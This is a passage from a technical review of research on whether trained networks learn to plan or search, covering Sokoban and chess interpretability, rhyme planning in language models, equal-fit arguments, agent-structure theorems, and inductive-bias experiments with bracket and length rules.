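2. Connections between neighbouring squares extend these pieces, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet.
3. At walls and other obstacles, the network produces negative numbers. The same connections carry these back along the path and erase it, which leaves room for another route.
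4. If two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

They tested the last step on a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route soon pushed out the other, but after they cut the connections between the two directions, both stayed active. The network holds two candidate routes at once and has a way of settling on one, which is much of what the study from the year before had failed to find.

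The network doesn't measure the lengths of the routes it compares, however. It usually takes the shorter route, but only because a shorter route joins up sooner. In one test, Taufeeque and colleagues gave it two partly drawn routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in, and it chose the longer one. It still generates routes, works out where they lead and selects one, which is close to search and much closer than anything shown in Leela's network. Taufeeque and colleagues regard it as a real example of the learned optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues had described as a possibility.

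### What a preference would require

The studies of Leela and Sokoban supply only part of the evidence that a claim of preference needs:

| Needed for a claim of preference | Leela | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| A rival that fits equally well | Long patterns are a candidate, but no study trained a network known to use only them | No known rival reaches the same success rate |
| Many independent runs | One trained network | Five runs of one design, examined for the same mechanism |
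| Varied architectures | One | Mainly one, with some evidence from others |
| A count of networks that did not plan | None | None |

Jenner and colleagues accurately describe their results as an existence proof. Cruz's study improves our understanding of the look-ahead in Leela's network, but it doesn't add a second training run.

Taufeeque and colleagues looked for the mechanism in four more Sokoban networks trained from different random starts. All four had path channels and the connections that extend them, and most had clear competition between routes. If only half of all runs produced path channels, the chance of finding them in all four would be 1 in 16. This result is far more informative than a single planner, and it suggests that this architecture, trained in this way on Sokoban, usually learns to plan.

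Finding planning inside a network that plays Sokoban does not show a preference for learning it, because Sokoban may offer no equally good alternative. The network solves more levels when it has time to improve its plan, so better planning earns more reward. Reinforcement learning would then push towards planning even if the network had no bias in that direction. To distinguish a bias from the effect of reward, someone would have to find a network that solves just as many levels without planning, or change the levels until one could.

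The architecture may also account for much of the planning. Each layer passes information between neighbouring squares, which is what the network needs to extend a path one square at a time. Taufeeque and colleagues warn that a transformer or another design might learn a different algorithm. They also chose this network because earlier researchers had agreed that it seemed to plan, so it was not picked at random from the networks that play Sokoban.

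Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in versions of the network that run their layers a different number of times, in a version trained on a small Pac-Man game, and in a non-recurrent ResNet that plays Sokoban. Guez and colleagues found that repeating layers within a move was not essential for good play. A network with nine different layers run once per move solved 94% of medium levels, compared with 91.5% for three layers run three times, while ordinary deep ResNets did less well than the best recurrent networks. Planning is therefore not limited to one network, but none of these comparisons measured how often each design learns to plan. Bush and colleagues leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

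A count of networks that failed to learn planning could be too high, because researchers can overlook a planner. The team that studied Sokoban found no competing plans in 2024, but did find them in 2025 with a more direct way to read a network of the same design. If someone examined 100 networks and reported that 60 did not plan, some of the 60 might have plans in a form that the probes could not read.

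The choice of chess puzzles creates a further problem. Jenner and colleagues wanted to study look-ahead, so they kept positions that a weaker network got wrong. Simple patterns tend to give the wrong move in those positions, so a network that looks ahead can match its training targets better than one that relies on simple patterns. A preference would show in positions where both methods lead to the same move, but the filter removed most of those.

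## Signs of planning ahead in language models, and what scale adds

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training rewards it only for predicting the next one. Rhyming verse is a good place to look for planning because the rhyme comes at the end of the line, after the words that have to lead to it. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The finished line does not show whether the model chose "rabbit" first and then found words to lead there, or wrote most of the line with no ending in mind and then picked a word that fit both the sense and the rhyme.

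The first method is possible because attention lets the model use something it computed at the end of the first line throughout the second.

### Two conditions for planning a word

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen give the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could easily predict its future outputs, but producing them takes no planning.

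Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for planning. The first is forward planning, in which an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write the words that lead up to it. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model might represent Austin as soon as it reaches "Texas", and removing that representation might stop it from writing "Austin". This would meet the first condition but probably not the second, since "is" would come next whatever the capital was.

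Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude 3.5 Haiku met both conditions in the carrot couplet. They found features, which are patterns of internal activity that correspond to a concept, for "rabbit" and "habit" active at the line break. When they suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the middle of the line changed along with its ending. They also injected features for a chosen word into 25 other poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) add in *What's the Plan?* that the evidence comes from a small number of examples in one closed model.

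### Choosing between "a" and "an"

Hanna and Ameisen also looked for signs of planning in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights. Their simplest task was completing sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The answer is "an accountant", so the model needs to represent "accountant" before it can choose "an".

The largest model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it. The two smallest always wrote "a", and the others fell in between. Not knowing the later word doesn't fully explain the failures. On a similar task, models with fewer than 14 billion weights could work out how many dogs were left but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog".

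The models had features for the planned noun, and changing these features affected the choice of article. Setting them to zero made "an" less likely when a model had chosen correctly. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely when a model had chosen wrongly, even in the models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Neither change had much effect when the correct article was "a". When Hanna and Ameisen froze the model's other features, the effect of the "accountant" feature on "an" mostly disappeared. The noun feature therefore seems to act through separate features for choosing the article, rather than raising the probability of "an" directly.

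"A" is more common than "an", so a model that always writes "a" is right most of the time without planning. But it is wrong before every vowel sound, so a model that plans fits ordinary text better.

### Couplets in many models

To test longer-range planning, Hanna and Ameisen had the models complete 985 couplets. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. At the end of the first line, the researchers turned down the features for its rhyme and turned up those for another. The larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which meets the first condition.

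To test the second condition, they removed the last word of each line written under this intervention and had the model complete it again, with the intervention still on. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as when it started from the original line, so the altered lines did not lead up to the new rhyme any better. The models seemed to write most of the line with little planning, then retrieve the rhyming sound from the first line as the end approached. A few features did prepare for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

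Maar and colleagues tested 23 models from four families, with between 1 and 32 billion weights, and reached a more positive conclusion. They used 1,050 opening lines from ten groups of rhyming words. To steer a model from "sick" to "pain", for example, they took its average internal state at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain" and subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick". They multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the model's state at a single token. In most models, the second line then ended with the new rhyme about as often as the model rhymed without steering.

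To test whether the middle of the second line was written to fit the rhyme, researchers deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to fill in the missing word. If the model still tends to complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the earlier words in the line must lead towards it. In all 23 models, the new word belonged to the original rhyme group more often than expected by chance. Lines written under steering led towards their new rhyme about as often.

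The team found a similar effect with 500 questions. Steering a model towards the answer "heart" instead of "eye" also made it more likely to write "a" instead of "an" before the answer. They conclude that all language models with at least a billion weights plan in this way.

The disagreement about couplets may come partly from the tests. Maar and colleagues required only a better-than-chance result, which even slight preparation can produce. Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a steered line led to the new rhyme better than the original line did. They kept steering while the model finished the line, which could have hidden a small difference. Both results would make sense if the models prepare for a rhyme only in the last few words of a line. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues traced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets to two attention heads, which usually mattered only towards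 the end of the line.

### Information that a model holds but does not use

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) compared the information a probe could read from a model with the information the model used, across 14 models from three families. In the largest model of each family, a probe could predict the coming rhyme much better from the line break than from the first word of the next line. The signal generally grew with scale.

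They then took five pairs of opening lines with different last words, such as "fright" and "fear". At one token, they replaced the model's internal state with its state from the other line, in every layer at once. The table gives the share of second lines that took the other line's rhyme:

| Model | State replaced at the last word | State replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
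| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3-70B | 75% | 2% |

In the ten models not shown, replacing the state at the line break produced the other rhyme at most 7% of the time. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on rhyme information at the line break. Around its 30th layer, a few attention heads copied that information from the last word to the line break, and five of these heads accounted for most of the effect.

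From the probes alone, Ma and Rui might have concluded that all three families learn to plan at the line break as the models get larger. But the models other than Gemma-3-27B kept drawing on the last word of the first line. They may still have prepared for the rhyme while writing the second line, since this experiment measured only how that line ended. Scale alone can't explain the difference, because the Llama model is more than twice the size of Gemma-3-27B. And one training run at each size isn't enough to tell whether another run of Gemma-3-27B would have developed the same mechanism.

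### Choosing the word on arrival

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion weights. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", but no features met the paper's criteria for planning, which resemble the two conditions above. The features for "habit" mattered only at the last word.

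The same model did plan in some programming tasks. Nainani and colleagues could classify 24 of 60 tasks that it solved correctly, and found that 13 involved planning and 11 did not. In one that involved planning, the model was already representing the "2" in a formula containing (n+2) when it wrote the formula's opening bracket. Suppressing that representation made the model switch from the formula to a method that failed. The researchers found no clear rule for when the model planned.

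Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku result in four open models with between 0.6 and 2.6 billion weights. In one experiment, Jacopin injected features for a word at the line break and let the model write the whole next line. In one version on Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 cases, but the line's ending did not change to rhyme with it. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", begins with the injected word but keeps the poem's own rhyme. The injection did not redirect the rhyme in any of the three models Jacopin tested this way, although in the smallest one the injected word hardly ever appeared in the line.

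Jacopin might have injected the wrong features, so a further test instead replaced Gemma 2 2B's entire internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines with the replacement and 4 of 1,260 without it, a difference that could easily be chance. The experiment could have detected a shift in about 1.4% of lines.

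The simplest explanation is that these models choose the rhyme when they reach it. Jacopin only infers this from the absence of a plan, and describes planning at the line break as "not recovered" rather than refuted. The replacement also left the previous line's rhyming word unchanged. If Gemma 2 2B draws on that word directly, as most of Ma and Rui's models did, it could have prepared for the rhyme without storing anything important at the line break.

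### Planning a word without searching

Haiku represented both "rabbit" and "habit" before it began its line, but that alone doesn't show that it searched. To search, it would also have to work out where each option leads and compare the results. The sound of "grab it" could activate both words without the model working out a line for either.

Nainani and colleagues found something similar in the version of Gemma-2-2B without instruction tuning (further training to follow requests). In the formula task, the model represented both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and followed the incorrect one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model produced the right formula. There was no sign that it had checked which of the two would work.

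Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked more directly for signs that a network represents alternatives. They trained small transformers on graphs with two correct paths to a goal and one decoy. Before a network wrote its answer, its internal state shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it did not take as with the decoy. For longer paths, the ratio fell to 1.45. The researchers do not treat shared information as a direct measure of planning. A network could get this information by tracing all the links back from the goal, without comparing the two correct paths.

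Writing a couplet also requires much less look-ahead than solving the star graphs that Xu and colleagues used, where a model has to trace several links before it can choose its first step. For a couplet, the model needs only a rhyming word and a few words that lead to it.

### More models, but no equal rival

Testing many models is more informative than finding one that plans, because it shows that some preparation for a later word is common, while strong reliance on the line break is rare. However, the models are not all independent. Maar and colleagues tested each model with and without instruction tuning, except one available only in its tuned form, so their 23 models come from about 12 original training runs. The models differ in design and data as well as size, and nobody trained the same one repeatedly to see how often planning appeared.

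Hanna and Ameisen suggest that models learn to plan only after they have exhausted simpler ways to reduce their loss. They argue that backward planning takes up a lot of a model's capacity because the model has to learn it separately for each kind of task, and a small model may not have room for all of them. Teacher forcing may also weaken the pressure to plan, since it supplies the correct "an" even when the model has predicted "a". These ideas could explain why planning increases with size, but the experiments did not test them. Larger models also fit their training data better, so planning could increase because a better fit requires it rather than because of a preference for planning.

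*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) distinguishes two reasons why a model's internal state might help it with later words. The first, pre-caching, is that the model computes something of no immediate use because it will help later. The second, breadcrumbs, is that the information most useful for the next word also happens to help with later ones.

One study trained some transformers without the part of the gradient that adjusts earlier computations to help with later predictions. On an artificial task that required preparation, ordinary training reduced the loss to 0.003 in one setting, while the altered training left it at 1.03, not far below the loss of 1.26 from always answering zero. Ordinary training therefore produced preparation when the task required it.

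On ordinary text, small models such as GPT-2 lost little from the altered training, so a solution without pre-caching fitted the data almost as well. A model with 2.8 billion weights lost more. If that trend continues, larger models would prepare more for later words because doing so improves their predictions, even if training had no preference for planning.

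## Equal fit: separating what the data require from what the learner favours

If larger language models prepare for later words because doing so improves their predictions, the data are enough to explain why they plan. But a trained network could instead plan because training favoured planning over another solution that fitted the data equally well, or because that run happened to learn planning when most runs with the same set-up would have learned something else.

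Suppose someone trains 100 networks on mazes where stepping towards the exit always finds the shortest route, and another 100 on mazes where that rule sometimes leads into a dead end. All 200 networks are large enough to use either search or the rule.

| Training mazes | Runs that end in search | Runs that end in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| The rule always works | 30 | 70 |
| The rule sometimes fails | 95 | 5 |

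The rule had a higher loss than search on the mazes that produced 95 searching networks, so gradient descent would tend to move networks away from the rule even if training did not favour search. The other five runs got stuck at a worse solution. Only the mazes where the rule always works can reveal a preference, and there training favours the rule by 70 runs to 30.

Even with those mazes, one run isn't enough, because a single network would have a 30% chance of searching. Researchers have trained many networks on data that two rules fit equally well, using simpler tasks such as classifying strings of brackets.

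### What counts as equal fit

Two solutions fit equally well if they have the same expected loss, which is the average loss over the whole distribution that the training examples come from. For two settings of the weights, θ₁ and θ₂, this means

E[L(θ₁, x)] = E[L(θ₂, x)]

where x is a random example from that distribution and L is the loss on it. L leaves out any penalty on large weights, because a solution that wins through the penalty wins through a bias of the learner and not through the data.

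It isn't enough for the losses to match on the training set. Bachmann and Nagarajan's networks memorised first steps that fitted the training graphs but were useless on new ones.

Equal accuracy doesn't establish equal fit either. Suppose a maze has two equally short routes, and each appears in half of the training examples. A network that gives each first move a probability of 0.5 has an average loss of 0.69 on that move. One that gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 1.20. Both networks always take a shortest route, but gradient descent would push the second towards equal probabilities. In a large dataset, even a loss difference too small to affect accuracy can determine which solution training reaches.

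The network must also be able to represent both solutions at its actual size. No network could hold a table of every eight-by-eight maze, so if training on such mazes produces search, that doesn't show a preference for search over tables. Likewise, a very shallow network may be unable to search far enough, and if it learns a rule of thumb for that reason, we can't conclude that training favoured one.

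Some methods that fit the training data equally well give different outputs on inputs outside the training distribution, as search and the rule do in mazes with dead ends, so researchers can use those inputs to tell them apart. Other methods match on every input. In the nine-room mazes, for example, a complete table of 32,768 entries gives the same move as a perfect search in every position. Researchers would have to look inside the network to tell which it was using, and Mingard and colleagues' method of counting functions would count the two as one function. The difference can still matter, because a network's internal method affects what it can learn next.

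### Short paths without search

The maze rule is only an illustration, but trained networks can also find short paths without searching. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on about a million problems in graphs of 3 to 10 nodes. Each network received a list of links, a start and a goal, and had to write out a shortest path. The networks were 99.42% accurate on new graphs. One-layer networks could not learn the task.

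In Cohen and colleagues' networks, the first layer gave each link a position in an abstract space, where links close together in the graph tended to be close together too. In the second layer, some attention heads picked out the links at the current node and others the links at the goal. The researchers found no sign that the networks built longer paths out of shorter ones, as standard shortest-path algorithms do.

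These positions resembled those from a standard calculation called a spectral decomposition. The calculation treats every link as a point and connects two points if their links share a node, then finds the broadest patterns of closeness among the points and uses them as coordinates. In the network with four attention heads, distances between links correlated at 0.92 with distances from this calculation.

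The researchers turned what they had found into a path-finding program:

1. Give every link in the graph a position.
2. Measure the distance from each link at the current node to each link at the goal.
3. Follow the link with the smallest distance, and repeat from the new node.

In the nine-room maze, a single coordinate for each doorway is enough. One version of the calculation gives these numbers:

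| Doorway | Position |
|---|---|
| A1 to A2 | 0.45 |
| A1 to B1 | 0.26 |
| B1 to C1 | −0.03 |
| C1 to C2 | −0.39 |
| C2 to C3 (exit) | −0.40 |

A1's doorway to B1 is closer to the exit doorway than its doorway to A2 is (0.66 versus 0.85), so the agent goes right. The same rule then takes it through C1 and C2 to the exit. The agent never traces either route or works out its length. This resembles reading cached values, except that the network calculates new positions for each graph.

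The program solved 99.32% of the test problems, almost the same share as the transformer. One coordinate was enough for about 80% of the graphs. For the rest, the researchers used more coordinates, apparently choosing the number according to what worked. A network can't check its answer in this way, so the score probably overstates the program's performance.

Cohen and colleagues tested the explanation better by predicting how large a network would need to be. A graph of 10 nodes can have up to 45 links, so they expected a network to need more than 45 numbers per token to represent them all. Networks with 64 or more learned the task, while one with 32 failed. When the graphs had at most 25 links, 32 was enough. These results support the explanation, although any other method that keeps track of every link might need as many numbers per token.

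This is a real non-search solution, but the experiment doesn't show that training favoured it over search. In two layers, the path merging that Saparov and colleagues found covers only about four links, and some shortest paths in these graphs had nine. Two layers may therefore have been too few to search these graphs.

### A preference between two kinds of memory

*Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* comes much closer to showing a preference under controlled conditions. The networks it studies store one fixed graph in their weights. In the simplest experiments, a network receives a node and must name a node linked to it, and every link appears in training.

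There are two ways to store the links. In associative memory, each node u has an arbitrary code Φ(u), and a separate table of weights W records which codes go together. The network's score for v as a neighbour of u is

Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v)

In geometric memory, the codes themselves carry the information, and the score in the simplest case is

Φ(u) · Φ(v)

This score is high when the two codes point in similar directions, so training has to arrange the codes like places on a map. The map also relates nodes that never appeared together in training. In a path-star graph, for instance, nodes on the same arm end up close together.

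A network can recall a node's neighbours with either kind of memory, but geometric memory is more useful for finding paths. To find the first step from the centre to the node at the end of an arm, a network with associative memory has to trace the links back from that node one by one, which is very hard to learn. A network with geometric memory can instead pick the centre's neighbour that lies closest to that node.

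The researchers trained networks on all the links in a path-star graph and on the correct first step for 75% of the arms. The networks then found the first step on the remaining arms with up to 100% accuracy, in graphs of up to 50,000 nodes. When the researchers froze the node codes, which prevented a map from forming, the networks failed.

Ordinary transformers, the recurrent network Mamba and simpler networks all formed such maps, even when they trained only on links. The researchers tested the obvious explanations:

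| Possible reason for the map | What the researchers found |
|---|---|
| The task requires information about distant nodes | Maps formed when the task asked only about direct links |
| The network can't store a plain table | With the codes frozen, the same networks fitted small graphs by association |
| Weight decay or dropout discourages a table | Maps formed without either |
| Gradient descent finds a map more easily | On a small path-star graph, association took 2 updates and a map took about 100 |
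| A map is more compact | For path-stars and cycles, a table takes at most twice as much space, and sometimes no more |

The networks fit the links by association early in training and then move towards a map. This is unusually good evidence of a preference, because the same architecture can represent both solutions and gradient descent reaches association first. In the path-star experiments where the graph was part of the input, however, training mostly failed to find the better solution. The associative memory and the map also show that two solutions can give the same answers throughout the training task but differ in what the network can learn afterwards.

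However, the researchers don't show that the two memories have exactly the same expected loss. Without a penalty on large weights, gradient descent keeps moving only while it can still lower the loss. The networks' probabilities may therefore have become slightly more accurate as the maps formed, so the two memories could differ slightly in fit. The researchers also suspect that transformers end up with a mixture of map and table, but leave open how much of a graph a network stores in each way.

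The map lets the network choose the right first step without tracing the path, so the preference isn't for planning either. If this result bears on planning at all, it suggests that training can favour a solution that makes planning unnecessary.

The cause is unknown. To look for the source of the map, the researchers studied a network with nothing between its input codes and its output scores. During training, its codes settled on the broadest patterns in the graph, such as which arm a node belongs to, and finer patterns faded. This happened even when each code had more numbers (100) than the graph had nodes, and with no penalty on large weights.

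Those broad patterns also dominate when one follows many links in a row, which explains how a network that has seen only direct links can hold information about distant nodes. But the simple network has no separate table, so its behaviour can't explain why a network with one would learn a map instead. The researchers suggest that a subtler measure of complexity, such as how sharply the loss rises around each solution, may explain this. Changing the learning rate, weight decay or starting weights also shifted the balance between map and table.

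### What good performance requires

Some researchers have tried to prove that capable agents must have certain internal structures, whatever the learner favours. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that always sees the full state of its environment and can pursue many goals, each with up to n subgoals. For every goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

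They prove that someone who knows only the agent's choices can then reconstruct a world model, meaning the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another. If the true probability is P, the error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth.

In the proof, the agent chooses between bets. For example, a sticky door might open 70% of the time. The agent can bet that in 100 tries it will get through at most k times, or that it will get through more than k times. A capable agent chooses "more than k" when k is well below 70 and "at most k" when k is well above it. The value of k at which it switches shows how often the door opens.

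Richens and colleagues also tested the idea on agents that failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumption. The researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model if the agents did well on average over long goals. But they prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not contain such a model.

Later work covers more realistic agents. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that sometimes act at random or see only part of their environment, and requires success at fewer goals. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average. For example, suppose an agent bets on whether an outcome with a 90% chance will happen. If its success rate is at least 95% of the best possible, it can bet the wrong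 way at most about 5.6% of the time.

Nayebi also proves that an agent can do well on two histories that call for opposite bets only if its memory distinguishes them. This applies only to distinctions that the tasks test, so even perfect performance on them does not require an agent to represent a difference that never affects the answer.

All these theorems describe what good performance requires. Where they apply, every solution that performs well enough contains the information. Training could not have favoured an equally good solution without it, because none exists.

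An agent can also contain a world model without searching. The method of Richens and colleagues uses only the agent's choices, so it would extract the same model from an agent that searched and from a huge table of the same choices. They acknowledge that their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan.

A more ambitious conjecture is that agent-like behaviour implies agent-like structure. AI safety researchers call the task of stating this precisely, and proving or disproving it, the agent structure problem. In one version, a system that reliably steers many different environments towards a particular outcome must have a world model, a representation of what it values and a planning process that uses both. Proving this would come close to showing that capable agents must search, but nobody has yet settled on an exact statement of the conjecture.

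A lookup table could copy any agent's behaviour over a limited period. Researchers have proposed ruling tables out by limiting the agent's size or by testing it in more environments than a table could cover. The environments also have to be varied enough. If they were all mazes without loops, for example, an agent could always get out by keeping to the left-hand wall, without a map or a plan.

It may also be hard to say what counts as a world model or a planning process. Someone could write an agent that alternates between improving its plan and sampling possible worlds to test that plan on, without storing a single best estimate of the world. The agent would plan well, but it would have no separate part that we could identify as the world model.

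A proof of the conjecture would show that no agent below a certain size could perform well enough without planning. Training would then have no adequate alternative to planning at those sizes, so the proof would not show a preference for planning.

### If real tasks always reward planning

If every important task rewards planning, then arguably it does not matter which of several equally good solutions training favours. The data would always require planning, so researchers could predict from the tasks alone that a network would learn it.

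Some systems may need to plan to succeed at their tasks. An agent that has to carry out long projects in unfamiliar settings, for example, probably can't succeed with habits alone. The more its training resembles the conditions of the necessity theorems, the less a preference for planning is needed to explain what it learns.

A task can reward planning without requiring it on every input. Suppose planning leads to a better answer on 2% of the training examples, while a stored pattern does just as well on the other 98%. Fitting the data then requires planning only on the 2%, so a network that plans on every input would fit no better than one that plans only on those examples. The two networks might still behave very differently in a new situation that looks familiar but calls for a different action.

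Near-ties in fit also occur with real data. For the small language models that Wu and colleagues studied, preparing for later words would have improved the fit only a little, so even a slight bias in the learner could have affected whether they learned to do it.

Even when the data require planning, they may not determine what the network plans for. Hubinger and colleagues imagined mazes in which every door is red. In these mazes, a network that plans routes to doors and one that plans routes to red objects choose the same moves, so they fit the training data equally well. The learner's bias or chance determines which one training produces.

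## Measuring a preference by training many networks on ambiguous data

Researchers can separate a learner's bias from chance by training many networks on data that two rules fit perfectly, then counting how many networks follow each rule on cases where the rules disagree.

Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2020), in *What They Do When in Doubt*, state the conditions formally. Let C₁ and C₂ be the rules, x an input and y its correct answer. On every training example,

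C₁(x) = C₂(x) = y

and on at least one test input,

C₁(x) ≠ C₂(x)

They illustrate this with a quiz. If f(3) = 6, what is f(4)? The answer is 6 if f always gives 6, 7 if it adds 3, and 8 if it doubles its input. The one known value fits all three rules, so a network's answer depends on its bias.

### Where the method comes from

The linguist Noam Chomsky argued that children rarely hear the sentences that would show them which of two rules forms English questions, yet they all learn the same rule. He concluded that people have an innate bias towards rules based on sentence structure rather than word order. Linguists call this the poverty of the stimulus argument.

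McCoy, Frank and Linzen (2020), in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?*, ran the same test on recurrent networks. To turn "The zebra does chuckle" into a question, a network can move either the main verb's auxiliary or the first auxiliary in the sentence. Every question in training fitted both rules. The rules produce different questions from "Your zebras that don't dance do chuckle". Moving the main verb's auxiliary gives "Do your zebras that don't dance chuckle?", while moving the first auxiliary gives "Don't your zebras that dance do chuckle?"

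McCoy and colleagues trained 100 networks of each design. Design details with no obvious connection to grammar reversed the result. In networks built from a component called a GRU, the median network chose the main verb's auxiliary 78% of the time with one type of attention and 17% with another. In simpler recurrent networks, the same switch raised the figure from 43% to 64%. Part of the GRU result may reflect how well the networks had learned the task, since the GRU networks with the first type of attention got only 77% of ordinary test sentences entirely right.

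The method is still in use. *Bearing Syntactic Fruit with Stack-Augmented Neural Networks* (2025) pairs 100,000 ambiguous training examples with 10,000 conflict cases for each task.

### Three rules and one training example

Kharitonov and Chaabouni turned their quiz into an experiment. Each network trained on a single example, in which a row of a's became a row of b's twice as long. They then tested it on rows up to three letters shorter or longer. The network could always give the output it had learned, add a fixed number of letters, or double the length. They trained 100 networks of each design and counted how many followed a rule without a single error. The results for an LSTM, another kind of recurrent network, with attention were:

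| Length of the training input | Same output every time | Adds | Doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 28% |
| 15 | 0% | 15% | 83% |
| 20 | 0% | 0% | 98% |

All three rules fit each of these training examples, but the example's length determined which rule most runs followed. Transformers gave the same output every time in all 100 runs, whatever the example's length.

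Counting only perfect runs discards a lot of information. In another task, the networks learned from rows of nine letters, such as aaaabaaaa, and had to output the middle one. The middle letter is also the fifth, so "take the middle letter" and "take the fifth letter" both fit. On rows of other lengths, 5% of LSTMs without attention always took the middle letter and none always took the fifth. The other 95% followed neither rule every time, and the count doesn't show which rule they were closer to.

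Kharitonov and Chaabouni therefore also measured description length, which is how much information it takes to specify a rule's answers to someone who has the network. Suppose Alice has the test questions and the answers that one rule gives, while Bob has only the questions. Both have identical copies of the network, already trained on the ambiguous data. Alice sends Bob the answers in small batches, and after each batch they both retrain their copies with the new answers included. The better the network predicts an answer, the shorter the message Alice needs. An answer with probability p costs −ln p units, called nats, so the total for a rule is

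L = −Σ ln p(yₜ | xₜ, training data, earlier answers)

If the network gives one rule's first three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.95, their negative log probabilities sum to 0.693 + 0.223 + 0.051 ≈ 0.97 nats. If it gives the other rule's answers probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum is 4.02 nats. The first rule's total is lower, so the network is biased towards that rule.

In the middle-letter task, the LSTMs without attention needed 31.0 nats for the middle-letter rule and 61.8 for the fifth-letter rule, so they favoured the middle letter even though few runs followed that rule perfectly. Description length generally agreed with the counts where the counts were informative. But description length also depends on how quickly a network learns a rule from examples, so a rule could have a short description even if few networks would follow it after training on the ambiguous data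 alone.

### Counting brackets or nesting them

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, used the method to study how the set-up affects which rule transformers learn. Their networks classified strings of brackets as acceptable or not. Let o(j) and c(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first j symbols of a string of length n. The counting rule accepts the string if

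o(n) = c(n)

The nesting rule also requires that closing brackets never get ahead:

o(j) ≥ c(j) for every j from 1 to n

The training set contained only strings that both rules accept or both reject. The conflict cases were 1,000 strings that have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but break the nesting rule. The last column below is for a third rule, which Li and colleagues did not expect. It accepts any string that starts with an opening bracket.

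| String | Used for | Counting | Nesting | First symbol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | training | accept | accept | accept |
| `(()(` | training | reject | reject | accept |
| `))()` | training | reject | reject | reject |
| `())(` | conflict test | accept | reject | accept |
| `))((` | conflict test | accept | reject | reject |

They trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and three strengths of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), including zero. For each of these 18 combinations, they used five sets of starting weights and three orders of the training data. All 270 networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings of the kind used in training.

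On the conflict cases, the networks formed clusters:

| Layers | Without weight decay | With weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 of 30 followed the first-symbol rule, the rest leaned towards counting | all 60 counted |
| 2 | most leaned towards nesting | leaned towards nesting more reliably |
| 3 | results varied widely | leaned towards counting more often |

Only 28 networks followed the nesting rule closely, rejecting at least 90% of the conflict strings. Of these networks, 15 had two layers and 13 had three.

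Weight decay thus pushed two-layer networks towards nesting and three-layer networks towards counting, so studying only one depth would have led to the wrong conclusion about the other. The number of heads made no significant difference, but changing only the random starting weights or only the random order of the data sometimes changed the share of rejected conflict strings by more than 90 percentage points. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) showed that the mix of training strings also matters, by retraining networks on altered data that was still ambiguous.

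A preference can therefore reverse when one setting changes, but it doesn't always. Kharitonov and Chaabouni varied the size of their networks and the amount of dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training) and found that the preferred rule switched in only 3 of 136 settings. Low dropout did move networks towards the rule based on position. They suggest that this is why McCoy and colleagues, who used little dropout, saw LSTMs follow word order.

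The one-layer networks never learned the nesting rule, but this is weak evidence of a preference for counting, since a single layer of this size may be unable to represent nesting. The two- and three-layer networks are better evidence because some of them learned the counting rule and others learned the nesting rule.

The first-symbol cluster shows a limitation of the method, because a network may behave differently on conflict cases than on familiar inputs. The first-symbol rule gets only about 75% of the training strings right, so the 18 networks must have been doing something else on ordinary strings. Li and colleagues suggest that the rule was left over from early in training, since many one-layer networks that ended up counting seem to have followed it for a while. They also found it only in networks trained without weight decay, which tends to remove parts that a network no longer needs.

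About 55% of the conflict strings start with a closing bracket, so a network that follows the first-symbol rule rejects about 55% of them. If Li and colleagues had assigned every network that rejected more than half to the nesting rule, they would have misclassified all 18 of these networks. They avoided this by comparing the networks' answers string by string.

### Predicting the rule from inside the network

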